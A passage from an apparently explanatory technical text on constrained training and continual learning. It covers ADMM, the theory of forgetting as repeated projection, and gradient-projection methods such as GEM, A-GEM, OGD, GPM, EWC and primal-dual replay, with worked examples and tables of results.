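When h is zero inside a constraint set C and infinite outside it, the second update projects θ + u onto C, choosing the nearest point whatever the value of ρ. For the two-parameter example, f is the new loss and C is the strip. Starting from zero with ρ = 1, the first round gives θ = (0.5, 0.5), z = (0.1, 0.5) and u = (0.4, 0). The second gives θ = (0.35, 0.75), z = (0.1, 0.75) and u = (0.65, 0). After ten rounds, each coordinate of θ and z is within 0.001 of (0.1, 1). The first entry of u approaches 0.9, which is the multiplier 2.25 times the old-loss gradient 0.4. ADMM finds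 this value without computing that gradient, because the projection supplies the information.

If both parts are constraint sets, the first two updates are projections. Boyd and colleagues equate this case with Dykstra's method, but the two can give different answers. In the earlier example with the sets y ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 0, Dykstra's method went from (2, 1) to the nearest common point, (0.5, −0.5). The ADMM updates, with z starting at (2, 1) and u at zero, stop at (1, −1). ADMM keeps one correction vector, while Dykstra's method keeps one per set, and the problem given to ADMM requires only a point in both sets, not the nearest one. If f also included half the squared distance from the starting point, the solution would be the nearest common point.

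### With and without convexity

If both parts of the loss are convex and the Lagrangian has a saddle point (parameters and a multiplier that are each optimal given the other), ADMM shrinks the disagreement between the copies to zero and the total loss approaches its optimum. This still holds when the minimizations are inexact, as long as the errors add up to a finite total. Boyd and colleagues report that ADMM often reaches modest accuracy within a few tens of rounds but can take very long to reach high accuracy.

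For neural networks, these guarantees become local or conditional. Plain multiplier updates can miss a valid solution. In the cosine example they never settle, because the Lagrangian curves downwards for every fixed λ, just as the penalized loss does. PI control with enough damping recovered the correct answer at every constraint level that Ramirez and colleagues tested. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien give the general result that, with a large enough penalty parameter, the augmented Lagrangian can reach every local solution that satisfies certain regularity conditions, and that convergence near such a solution is geometric. Training must still start close enough to the solution, and "local" means only that no better allowed point lies nearby.

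Boyd and colleagues warn that ADMM may not converge on nonconvex problems, and that it may stop at a poor solution when it does. Wang, Yin and Zeng (2015), in *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*, prove convergence under certain conditions. For the template here, the constraint set can be almost any closed set, provided that each iteration projects first and then updates the model on the new loss. The loss must be smooth, with a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, and unless the set is bounded, the loss must grow without limit as the parameters do. The theorem also assumes that each projection and each minimization is exact, or that the errors have a finite sum, and nobody can ensure this for the constraint set of a large language model.

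### Where researchers use them

In all four fields, ADMM is used directly much less often than projection. Memory may be one reason, since ADMM also stores z and u, which for a 13-billion-parameter model are two more vectors of 13 billion numbers each, while a multiplier for one constraint is a single number.

Safe reinforcement learning relies heavily on multipliers. Liang, Que and Modiano described alternating primal and dual updates as a standard approach in *Accelerated Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018). *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a multiplier to train a small language model to be more helpful, under the constraint that its expected harmfulness stay below a threshold. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to assign a separate multiplier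 to each situation, and adds the quadratic term to stop those multipliers from fluctuating. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies splitting to a convex version of the problem.

In continual learning, *Learn-Prune-Share for Lifelong Learning* (2020) draws on earlier work that compresses networks with ADMM. Compression suits ADMM because the projection is easy. If at most 1,000 weights may be nonzero, the projection keeps the 1,000 largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. In safety fine-tuning, the closest method to ADMM is *Lisa* (2024), which alternates between two training states and penalizes drift between them, but has no equivalent of the third ADMM update.

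No model-editing method appears to use ADMM directly. Before AlphaEdit introduced its null-space projection, Fang and colleagues explain, editing methods typically added the error on preserved facts to the objective, which is a fixed penalty.

### Fixed and re-measured constraints

Strict null-space projection kept the old loss at zero in the example because the projector removed exactly the right direction. In practice a developer estimates that direction from data. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 10°, so that the projector allows movement along (0.17, 0.98) instead of (0, 1). Training then ends at about (0.20, 1.14), where the old loss is 0.081, four times the limit. (An error of 10° the other way gives 0.040, twice the limit.)

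The problem is not visible from within the procedure. Movement along the estimated protected direction is exactly zero, as intended. The loss on the new task is 0.329, lower than the 0.405 at the true constrained optimum, so a developer who watches only that task would think training had gone unusually well.

This projector enforces a fixed constraint, one that the developer estimates once and never measures again during training. A re-measured constraint is one whose violation the program checks and corrects as training proceeds. Multiplier methods work this way, and so can projection. At the current point θ, let g be the gradient of the old loss L. Close to θ, the loss at another point θ′ is approximately L(θ) + ⟨g, θ′ − θ⟩. Requiring this approximation to be at most τ gives a region with a flat boundary, and the projection onto it is

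θ_new = θ − [(L(θ) − τ)/‖g‖²] g,

if L(θ) exceeds τ. Otherwise θ stays where it is. This is Kaczmarz's formula with the violation and the gradient, both computed afresh, in place of a fixed equation. The factor in brackets acts as a multiplier that depends only on the current violation, while λ depends on the whole history.

At (0.20, 1.14) the violation is 0.061 and the gradient in the x direction is 0.80. The correction moves x by 0.061/0.80 ≈ 0.076, to 0.125, which lowers the old loss to 0.031. A second correction, using a recomputed gradient, lowers x to about 0.103 and the old loss to 0.021.

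| Method | Final point | Old loss (limit 0.02) | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed penalty, c = 1 | (0.2, 1) | 0.08 | 0.320 |
| Fixed penalty, c = 10 | (0.024, 1) | 0.0012 | 0.476 |
| Multiplier, augmented Lagrangian or ADMM, at convergence | (0.1, 1) | 0.02 | 0.405 |
| Null-space projection, correct direction | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.500 |
| Null-space projection, direction wrong by 10° | (0.201, 1.141) | 0.081 | 0.329 |
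| The same, after two linearized corrections | (0.103, 1.141) | 0.021 | 0.413 |

The corrected point is still slightly outside the strip. The old loss curves upwards, so its linear approximation underestimates the loss and each correction stops a little short. The guarantee is first-order, meaning that the correction is exact only if the loss is linear between the two points. The formula can also produce a very large step where the gradient is almost zero. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which applies the formula to safety fine-tuning, therefore caps the correction, so a single step may leave much of a large violation in place.

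A fixed penalty falls between the two kinds of constraint. Its gradient comes from the old loss at the current parameters, so a wrong estimate of the protected direction does not affect it, but the program never compares that loss with the limit. If the penalty instead uses an approximation of the old loss made before training, then, like a fixed projector, it does not account for later changes.

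Re-measurement requires the developer to keep examples of the old behaviour and evaluate the model on them throughout training, whereas a fixed projector needs them only once. It also corrects only the changes that appear on those examples, so it misses changes that appear only on other inputs.

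## Training on one task after another as repeated projection

In a linear model, ordinary training already performs projection, without the developer adding it. If the model learns tasks one after another and nothing protects the old ones, each round of training projects the parameters onto the set of solutions to the current task. Results about alternating projections therefore also describe how much the model forgets.

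### Gradient descent finds the nearest solution

A linear model with parameters w maps an input x to the number ⟨w, x⟩. A task consists of several inputs, which form the rows of a matrix X, and a vector y of correct outputs. If the model is overparameterized, meaning that it has more parameters than the task has examples, many settings of w satisfy Xw = y exactly. These settings form an affine subspace called the task's solution set.

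The gradient of the squared error ‖Xw − y‖² is 2Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the inputs, so gradient descent can change w only by adding weighted sums of the inputs. Every direction inside the solution set is perpendicular to all the inputs, because moving along it leaves every answer unchanged. Gradient descent therefore moves w perpendicular to the solution set, and if it runs until the error is zero, it ends at the solution nearest to where it started. Suppose a task has one example, with input (1, 1) and answer 2, and training starts at (3, 1). Gradient descent moves diagonally to (2, 0), the same point that Kaczmarz's formula gave for the equation x + y = 2.

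In general, training on task t gives

w_t = w_{t−1} + X_t⁺(y_t − X_t w_{t−1}),

where the pseudoinverse X_t⁺ turns the current errors into the smallest parameter change that removes them. Now suppose that some w* solves every task, so that y_t = X_t w*. Subtracting w* from both sides gives

w_t − w* = (I − X_t⁺X_t)(w_{t−1} − w*) = P_t(w_{t−1} − w*),

where P_t is the projector onto the null space of task t's inputs. After k tasks,

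w_k − w* = P_k ⋯ P_2 P_1(w_0 − w*).

Each round of training removes the part of the parameter error that affects the current task's answers and leaves the rest. Methods that protect old tasks instead project the update into the null space of the old inputs.

### How bad forgetting can get

Evron and colleagues analysed this product of projectors in 2022. They assume that training starts at zero, that a single w* of length at most 1 fits every task exactly, and that no data matrix has a singular value above 1, which only fixes the scale. They define forgetting as the squared error on a task, averaged over all tasks seen so far. Under these assumptions, forgetting is at most the average squared distance to the tasks' solution sets, and it cannot exceed 1.

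The model can get worse at earlier tasks even though its distance to w* never grows. The paper constructs sequences of k tasks, each seen once, for which forgetting is at least 1 − c/√k for some constant c.

A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose the solution sets are lines through w* in a plane, each turned by 0.9° from the one before, and the error is 1 unit long after the first task. Each projection shortens the error by only about 0.01%. After a hundred projections, the error is still 0.988 units long, but it is now perpendicular to the first line. The squared error on the first task has risen from zero, right after training on it, to 0.98. The average over all the tasks is about 0.49, because the later lines are closer in direction to the current error. If the sequence begins with 900 more copies of the first task, the average rises to 0.93.

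Forgetting this severe requires a long sequence of tasks in an unfavourable order. Evron and colleagues call an ordering catastrophic only if its worst-case forgetting does not tend to zero. They prove that repeating a fixed cycle of tasks, or drawing tasks at random, is never catastrophic.

### Two tasks and the angle between them

When a model alternates between two tasks, forgetting after k rounds of training (k/2 cycles) is at most the largest value of

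½ (cos²θ)^(k−1) sin²θ

over the nonzero principal angles θ between the tasks. The factor ½ is there because the model has no error on the task it has just learned.

| Angle between the tasks | After 1 cycle | After 10 cycles | After 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 0.015 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0000005 | practically 0 |
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.008 | practically 0 |
| 1° | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00008 |

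After one cycle, intermediate angles cause the most forgetting, and there is none if every angle is 0° or 90°. This agrees with experiments on deep networks, which forget little when two tasks are very similar or very different. With more cycles, the most harmful angle moves towards zero, from 13° after 10 cycles to 1.3° after 1,000. This happens because nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at first, but repetition corrects it very slowly. The bound described earlier limits forgetting to roughly 1/(2e(k − 1)) at any angle, where e ≈ 2.718.

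### Many tasks, in a cycle or at random

For a repeating cycle of three or more tasks, Evron and colleagues prove that worst-case forgetting is at most

T² · min{1/√k, d/k},

where T is the number of tasks, d the number of parameters and k the number of rounds. They also show that it can be as large as T²/(24ek), so the factor T² is unavoidable.

The upper bound holds because a model with a large error on some task must move a long way when that task returns. The move reduces the squared distance to w*, which starts at 1 at most and can never rise. The squared distance to the solution set of the m-th task in the cycle is at most m times the reduction in squared distance to w* over the next full cycle. The rest of the proof shows that the reduction per cycle must shrink as the cycles continue, whatever the data.

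The bound is too loose to predict forgetting in a short run. Forgetting cannot exceed 1, so T²/√k is informative only when k is larger than T⁴. For 10 tasks, k must exceed 10,000, which means more than 1,000 cycles through the tasks.

If the tasks come in random order, the expected forgetting is at most 9d/k, regardless of the number of tasks. Evron and colleagues compared random and cyclic orders on 128 two-dimensional tasks chosen to be difficult for the cyclic order, and the random order did better.

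### Sharper rates since 2022

The factor d makes the random-order bound useless for large models. With a million parameters, the bound does not rule out maximum forgetting until the model has trained on about nine million tasks. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed this factor in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*. They proved that training to convergence on a whole task equals one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on one randomly chosen piece of data at a time. The step has size 1, and the loss is half the squared distance to the task's solution set. They then analyzed SGD to get a bound proportional to k^(−1/4), whatever the number of parameters.

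No continual learning method can guarantee a faster rate than 1/k in this setting, according to *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025), which reaches that rate with a penalty on parameter movement that grows over time. For training without a penalty, Dereziński and Dong reached k^(−3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026). In June 2026 they reported the optimal rate, 1/k, in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*. Gemini Deep Think connected the problem to a branch of functional analysis, though its argument was incomplete and cited a nonexistent theorem. Dereziński and Dong passed the connection on to ChatGPT Pro, which proved the 1/k rate.

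In October 2026, Schliserman and Koren gave an explicit constant. If forgetting is half the squared distance to a solution set, averaged over the tasks seen, its expected value after k tasks is at most 10/k times the initial squared distance to w*, or 1% of it after 1,000 tasks. For general convex sets, their bound replaces 10/k with 129(ln(ek))²/k, which doesn't improve on the trivial bound until about 34,000 tasks.

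Random order can reduce forgetting even when no task is repeated. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues prove that if the model sees each of T tasks once, in shuffled order, expected forgetting falls at least as fast as T^(−1/4). In the rotating-lines example, shuffling would make consecutive tasks differ by about 30° on average instead of 0.9°, so the error would shrink quickly. Deliberately choosing a very different task each time is less reliable. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) constructs a case in which this strategy leaves an average loss of about 1/8 after one pass, however many tasks there are.

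For cyclic orders, Kong and colleagues (2023) proved a bound of T³/k, which does not depend on the number of parameters. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) gives a bound for tasks with one example each that depends on how similar the inputs are. It is proportional to the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the squared cosine of the angle between them. For 100 tasks in which every cosine is 0.1, this sum is 49.5, and the bound is about a hundred times smaller than the corresponding one from 2022.

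Random order is not always better. If the inputs are all perpendicular, the sum is zero and one cycle solves every task, while a random order would need about 519 draws on average just to visit all 100 tasks.

### Classification and margin sets

A classifier needs only the right sign, and the usual training losses approach zero without reaching it, so the parameters would grow forever. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, therefore add a weak penalty on movement. An example's margin is its label (+1 or −1) times ⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the model classifies it correctly. For each task they minimize

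Σ e^(−margin) + (λ/2)‖w − w_{t−1}‖²

and let λ shrink towards zero.

As λ shrinks, the solution grows in proportion to ln(1/λ). Let m be an example's margin after all the parameters are divided by ln(1/λ). The example then adds λ^m to the loss, while moving the rescaled parameters by 1 unit adds a penalty of λ(ln(1/λ))²/2. With λ = 10⁻¹⁰, this penalty is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. An example with a rescaled margin of 0.5 adds 10⁻⁵ to the loss, so increasing its margin is worth the penalty. At a margin of 1, the example adds only 10⁻¹⁰, so a further move is not worth it. In the limit, the rescaled solution is the nearest point at which every example has a margin of at least 1. Training on each task is thus a projection onto what Schliserman and colleagues later called the task's margin set.

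Margin sets of linear models are convex but not subspaces, so the limit need not be the joint solution nearest the starting point. When training starts at zero, the limit is at most twice as long as the shortest joint solution, w*.

However, being close to every margin set is better evidence of being close to a joint solution here than the equivalent is in regression. The squared distance to the set of joint solutions is at most 4‖w*‖²R² times the largest squared distance to any one margin set, where R is the largest input norm. In regression, no such bound holds for all data, as the earlier example of two lines at a tiny angle shows.

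This property makes convergence geometric. For random orders, the expected squared distance to the joint solutions after k rounds is at most ‖w*‖² times e^(−k/(4T‖w*‖²R²)), where T is the number of tasks. With 10 tasks and ‖w*‖R = 10, this factor falls to a tenth after about 9,200 rounds. The bound for cyclic orders reaches the same level after about 590,000 rounds. As in regression, a long sequence of unrepeated tasks can still cause severe forgetting.

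The result depends on the penalty. Many practitioners stop training early instead of adding a penalty, which can lead to different parameters when a task has more than one example, as Evron, Moroshko and colleagues show. Weighting the penalty by the Fisher matrix of earlier tasks prevents forgetting completely in linear regression, but not in classification. For example, if a classifier has two parameters and its first task has two perpendicular inputs of equal length, the Fisher matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the weighted penalty is no different from the plain one. In regression, the same two examples would already have fixed both parameters at values that also solve the later tasks.

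### Deep networks

Schliserman and colleagues extend the equivalence to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^r, where the degree r is fixed. For example, a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, has degree L if it has L layers and no bias terms. As λ shrinks, the parameters now grow in proportion to (ln(1/λ))^(1/r), but the balance between margin and movement is the same. The direction of the solution again approaches that of a projection onto the task's margin set.

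The theorem is weaker than the linear one in two ways. The margin sets are generally not convex, so there may be several nearest points, and the theorem does not determine which one training approaches. It also assumes that training finds a global minimum of the penalized loss, which gradient descent on a deep network may not do.

The earlier counterexample with four parameters and two tasks shows that forgetting can persist even if training does find the projections. Starting from zero, the first four projections take (u₂, v₂) to about (1, 0), (0.5, 1.12), (1.22, 0.70) and (0.84, 1.30). After each projection, the output is about 1 on the task just learned and about −1 on the other, where it should be at least 1. The last three moves have lengths 1.22, 0.83 and 0.71, so training might seem to be converging if we looked only at the parameters. Repeating the tasks in a different order doesn't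 remove the forgetting, whatever the order, and forgetting also persists in this example when training uses squared error.

The smoothness needed for local convergence rules out ordinary ReLU networks but allows activations such as squared ReLU. If the slope and curvature of the network's output are bounded, the two regularity conditions described earlier hold, and k rounds in random order multiply the bound on the error by e^(−k r²/(4MG²‖Θ*‖²)). Here M is the number of tasks, G is the bound on the slope, and Θ* is the nearby joint solution. For a cyclic order, M² replaces M in this factor.

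More tasks also shrink the region in which the theorem applies. With everything else fixed, going from 2 tasks to 100 makes the region's radius thousands of times smaller. Training may well converge from farther away, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Revisited tasks and a joint solution

The guarantees for long sequences depend on tasks repeating or arriving in random order. Evron and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that trains in the morning, at noon, in the evening and at night, and repeats the cycle the next day. By contrast, a chat model is usually fine-tuned on a customer's data after its safety training, and the developer may never return to the safety data. Even in the linear model, only the result for a single pass over two tasks applies to this case, and it allows a squared error of up to 0.25 on the first task.

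The guarantees also hold only if the tasks have a joint solution. Having many parameters makes such a solution plausible, but none exists if two tasks require different answers to the same input. The two solution sets are then parallel, and the model always gives the answer it learned last.

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, calculate what happens when each task has its own true solution. They measure forgetting as the increase in error on new data, and assume random Gaussian inputs. For two tasks without noise, n examples each and p parameters, expected forgetting is

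(n/p)‖w₂* − w₁*‖² − (n/p)(1 − n/p)‖w₁*‖².

With 100 examples, 1,000 parameters and true solutions of length 1, forgetting is −0.09 if the two solutions are the same, meaning the second task improves performance on the first. It is 0.11 if they are perpendicular and 0.31 if they are opposite. Adding parameters while keeping the number of examples fixed brings forgetting toward zero, but this is because the model learns less from the examples, and its error on new data approaches that of an untrained model.

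A developer can return to the safety task by keeping some safety examples and training on them again. But if the customer's data trains the model to answer requests that safety training taught it to refuse, there is still no solution that satisfies both tasks for training to approach.

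## Projecting gradients to protect earlier tasks

Several continual-learning methods keep a record of earlier tasks and use it to remove the part of each training update that would harm performance on those tasks. The record may consist of examples, gradients, directions in the layers' inputs, or an importance score for each parameter.

### Stored examples as half-spaces

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) stores some examples from each earlier task. At every training step, it computes the gradient g of the new loss and, for each old task k, the gradient gₖ of the loss on that task's stored examples. To first order, a small step along −g changes the loss on task k in proportion to −⟨g, gₖ⟩, so that loss does not rise if ⟨g, gₖ⟩ ≥ 0. If g violates this condition for any old task, GEM replaces it with the nearest vector that satisfies the condition for all of them.

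Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, reduce this to a single constraint. A-GEM draws a random batch of stored examples from all the old tasks together and computes the gradient r of their average loss. If ⟨g, r⟩ ≥ 0, it uses g unchanged. Otherwise it looks for the vector g̃ that minimizes ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to ⟨g̃, r⟩ ≥ 0. The Lagrangian is

½‖g̃ − g‖² − α⟨g̃, r⟩, with α ≥ 0.

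Setting its gradient with respect to g̃ to zero gives g̃ = g + αr. The nearest allowed vector lies on the boundary, so ⟨g + αr, r⟩ = 0. Solving for α gives α = −⟨g, r⟩/‖r‖², and therefore

g̃ = g − (⟨g, r⟩/‖r‖²) r.

For example, if g = (1, −2) and r = (1, 1), then ⟨g, r⟩ = −1 and ‖r‖² = 2, so g̃ = (1.5, −1.5). This vector is perpendicular to r, so a small step leaves the average old loss almost unchanged. The new loss still falls at 90% of the rate without projection, since ⟨g, g̃⟩ = 4.5 and ⟨g, g⟩ = 5.

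GEM's corrected update has the same form, g + Σ vₖgₖ, with a multiplier vₖ ≥ 0 for each old task. GEM finds the multipliers by solving a quadratic program with only one variable per old task. Calculating a separate gradient for every old task at every step takes more compute than solving this program. In Chaudhry and colleagues' tests, GEM took 3,442 seconds to train on a sequence of digit tasks and 5,238 seconds on a sequence of image tasks, while A-GEM took 477 and 449 seconds.

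Averaging can hide damage to a single task. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1), and g = (1, 0). The average is (1, 0.5), which has a positive dot product with g, so A-GEM leaves g unchanged even though it raises the second task's loss. GEM would use (0.5, 0.5) instead. On the stored image examples, the worst forgetting on any task was 5 percentage points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM. On test images, it was 14 with GEM and 15 with A-GEM, so GEM's extra protection hardly extended beyond the examples in its memory.

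Both methods are also weak when the old loss is at its minimum. In the earlier two-parameter example, the old loss was 2x² and training started at (0, 0). The old gradient is zero there, so nothing restricts the first step. With a step size of 0.3, x moves to 0.3 and the old loss rises to 0.18. After that, the projection stops x from moving further but never moves it back, because it requires only that the old loss not rise from its current value. GEM and A-GEM recompute the constraint's direction at every step but don't measure how much the old loss has already risen. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato partly counter this by adding a small constant to GEM's multipliers, which favours updates that lower the old losses.

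### Stored gradients

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) uses gradients of the model's outputs instead of its loss. Suppose the old loss 2x² comes from one example, on which the model outputs 2x and the correct answer is 0. The gradient of the loss is zero at x = 0, but the gradient of the output is (2, 0) everywhere. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) removes the component along (2, 0) from every update, so x stays at 0.

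After each task, OGD takes a sample of training examples and computes the gradient of the output for each example's correct class. It subtracts from each gradient the components along those already stored, which leaves a set of perpendicular vectors v₁, v₂, and so on. During later tasks the update is

g̃ = g − Σ (⟨g, vᵢ⟩/‖vᵢ‖²) vᵢ.

A small enough step along −g̃ still lowers the new loss, unless g̃ is zero, because ⟨g, g̃⟩ = ‖g̃‖².

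The protected outputs on the sampled examples do not change to first order. However, the stored gradients were computed when the old task ended, and OGD keeps no old data to recompute them. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made the method worse, which is consistent with the gradients going out of date. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that OGD is robust to forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization of very wide networks in which these gradients stay constant during training. They note that the gradients of real networks do change, which is an important limit on the result.

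In the original experiment, a small network learned five versions of the MNIST handwritten digits, each with the pixels in a different random order. OGD stored 200 gradients per task. After all five tasks, the network trained with OGD classified 79.5% of the first task's digits correctly, compared with 60.6% for plain training and 85.5% for A-GEM.

Each stored gradient contains one number per parameter. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 200 stored gradients contain 2.6 trillion numbers, which take up about 5 terabytes at two bytes each. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that the computation per update grows in the same proportion as the storage.

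### The null space of layer inputs

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, store directions in each layer's inputs, which take up far less space. As in the linear model, each row of a layer's gradient is a weighted sum of the current task's inputs to that layer. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) removes the part of each row that lies along old inputs. After each task it does the following for every layer:

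1. It passes a sample of training examples through the network and collects the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix.
2. It removes any directions that are already in memory and applies the singular value decomposition to the rest.
3. It adds the fewest new directions needed for the memory to account for a fraction ε of the inputs' total squared length.

If M has the stored directions as its columns, later training replaces the layer's gradient G with G − GMMᵀ.

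This guarantee is stronger than OGD's when the stored directions cover the old inputs completely. The first layer's outputs on old examples stay the same, so the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on through the network. The final outputs therefore do not change, however large the update. The argument covers only weight matrices, so Saha and colleagues used no bias terms and reused the first task's batch-normalization parameters for all later tasks.

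In practice ε is below 1. Suppose the squared singular values of the old inputs are 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5. With ε = 0.95, GPM protects two directions and leaves two free. With ε = 0.99, it protects three and leaves one. The lower threshold leaves more directions for learning new tasks, but it allows weight changes along the third direction, where a change of length 1 alters the old outputs by 1.5 in total squared error.

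*Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces Adam-NSCL, which finds the same kind of null space from a running covariance matrix of each layer's inputs. It projects the step computed by Adam, a widely used optimizer, instead of the raw gradient. The order matters because Adam rescales each parameter's step separately, which could turn a projected gradient back towards the protected directions. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) adds a projection on the output side of each layer, which removes changes in directions that the old losses were sensitive to. This reduces the leakage from an imperfect input null space, but leaves fewer directions for new learning.

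### Running out of free directions

Consider a layer with three inputs, one output and weights that start at zero. Each task has one example, and null-space projection protects every earlier task.

| Task | Input | Correct answer | Weights after training | Free directions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | (2, 3, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 4 | (2, 3, −1) | 0 |
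| 4 | (0, 1, 1) | 6 | (2, 3, −1) | 0 |

On the second task, ordinary training would change the first two weights equally. The projector blocks changes to the first, so only the second changes. By the fourth task, the projector maps every update to zero, and the layer still outputs 2 instead of 6. A better projection would not help, because the outputs for the first three tasks determine all three weights. Training on all four examples with equal weight would instead give an error of 1.33 on three of the tasks and none on the other. Researchers call the ability to keep old skills stability and the ability to learn new ones plasticity. Strict projection always favours stability when the two conflict.

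Learning becomes harder well before the last free direction disappears. If the second input had been (1, 0.1, 0), its component in the free directions would have a length of only 0.1. The second weight would then have to rise by 30 instead of 3, which would also change the output on the unprotected input (0, 1, 0) by 30. Gradient descent would close the gap about a hundred times more slowly than without projection.

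Saha and colleagues observed GPM's memory filling up in a real network. Once the memory is full, they write, "no new learning will be possible". After the network had learned five unrelated image datasets, GPM had constrained 78% of the gradient space. In the same architecture, twenty related tasks from one dataset, miniImageNet, filled 76% of the memory. Similar tasks share directions, so the memory used depends on how varied the tasks are as well as how many there are.

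A developer can free some directions by lowering ε, but this increases forgetting. The constraint may also be stricter than necessary, since Ikram and colleagues prove that it excludes some directions that preserve the old loss to second order.

### Elastic Weight Consolidation

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) makes changes costly without forbidding any. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, minimize

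L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θ* is the parameter setting after the old task and Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix there. EWC stores two extra numbers per parameter and adds little computation. It never runs out of directions, because a strong enough gradient can move any parameter, but like any fixed penalty it sets no limit on the old loss.

The diagonal also omits interactions between parameters. If an old output depends only on x + y, moving along (1, −1) leaves it unchanged and moving along (1, 1) changes it, but EWC penalizes both moves equally.

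Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. They capped each game's score at 1, which meant human-level play. Without EWC, the total across all ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, the agents learned several games, though they scored less than ten separately trained agents. The researchers then took an agent trained on one game and added random noise to its weights, only in directions that had no effect according to the Fisher estimate. This hurt the score as much as noise spread over all the weights in inverse proportion to their estimated importance. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which parameters do not matter.

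Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated EWC on two MNIST benchmarks, in a paper with the same title as the original, and confirmed that it greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. EWC does less well when the model sees each example only once. In that setting, Chaudhry and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 42.4% for EWC on 17 image tasks, compared with 42.9% for plain training and 62.3% for A-GEM. They suggest that EWC estimates the importance of weights poorly when the model has not converged.

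### Projection and plain replay

A-GEM's corrected update, g + αr, is a step of replay (also called rehearsal) in which α is the weight on the old examples. But A-GEM sets α to zero whenever the old and new gradients agree, while replay keeps training on the old examples throughout. Replay can therefore keep lowering the old loss, whereas A-GEM is designed only to stop it from rising.

Saha and colleagues compared the methods on four task sequences, giving replay and A-GEM about as much memory as GPM's maximum. The table shows the final average accuracy and, in brackets, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the model learned them.

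| Method | 10 permuted MNIST tasks | 10 CIFAR-100 tasks | 20 miniImageNet tasks | 5 unrelated datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 93.9% (−3) | 72.5% (0) | 60.4% (0) | 91.2% (−1) |
| Replay | 87.2% (−11) | 71.7% (−6) | 58.9% (−7) | 88.3% (−4) |
| A-GEM | 83.6% (−14) | 64.0% (−15) | 57.2% (−12) | 84.0% (−12) |
| EWC | 90.0% (−4) | 68.8% (−2) | 52.0% (−12) | 88.6% (−4) |
| Training on all tasks at once | 96.7% | 79.6% | 69.5% | 91.5% |

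A-GEM did worse than plain replay on every sequence. GPM did better, though by less than one point on CIFAR-100. It forgot nothing there but still finished 7 points below joint training, so preventing forgetting is not enough to match training on all the data together. Similarly, *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) lists Adam-NSCL at 75.0% and EWC at 70.8% on the same kind of CIFAR-100 sequence, although both had about 3 points of forgetting.

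In the last three sequences, each task had its own final layer, and the network was given the task each image came from. Saha and colleagues report that a replay method does better than GPM when the network must classify images among the classes of all the tasks without this information. They believe some replay is unavoidable in that setting and suggest combining the two methods. This harder setting is probably more relevant to language models, since a chat model's users don't label their requests by task.

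### Multipliers as replay weights

*Primal Dual Continual Learning* (Elenter, Javidi and colleagues, 2023) keeps replay but weights each old task k by a multiplier λₖ. Each old task has a limit εₖ on its average loss Lₖ over the stored examples. Training alternates between gradient steps on L_new + Σ λₖLₖ and the dual update described earlier, applied to each λₖ separately.

GEM recalculates its multipliers at each step from the gradients alone, whereas λₖ accumulates past violations. If the loss on an earlier task rises above its limit, λₖ grows and pushes the loss back down, so the constraint is fully re-measured.

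A large λₖ also indicates that protecting task k is limiting how well the model learns the current task. Elenter and colleagues therefore divide half of the memory equally among the earlier tasks and the other half in proportion to their multipliers. With room for 600 examples and three tasks whose multipliers are 2, 1 and 0, the tasks get 300, 200 and 100 examples. The equal half protects tasks that are easy to preserve now but may conflict with a later one.

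The tests covered handwritten digits, spoken commands, CT scans and small photographs, and the models were not given labels showing which task an example came from. Multipliers worked better than fixed replay weights, and dividing the memory unequally improved results further. In these tests too, A-GEM tended to do worse than replay. With a small memory, the results on spoken commands were modest. This fits the theory, since a multiplier based on only a few examples is unreliable. In some settings, no method clearly beat plain replay.

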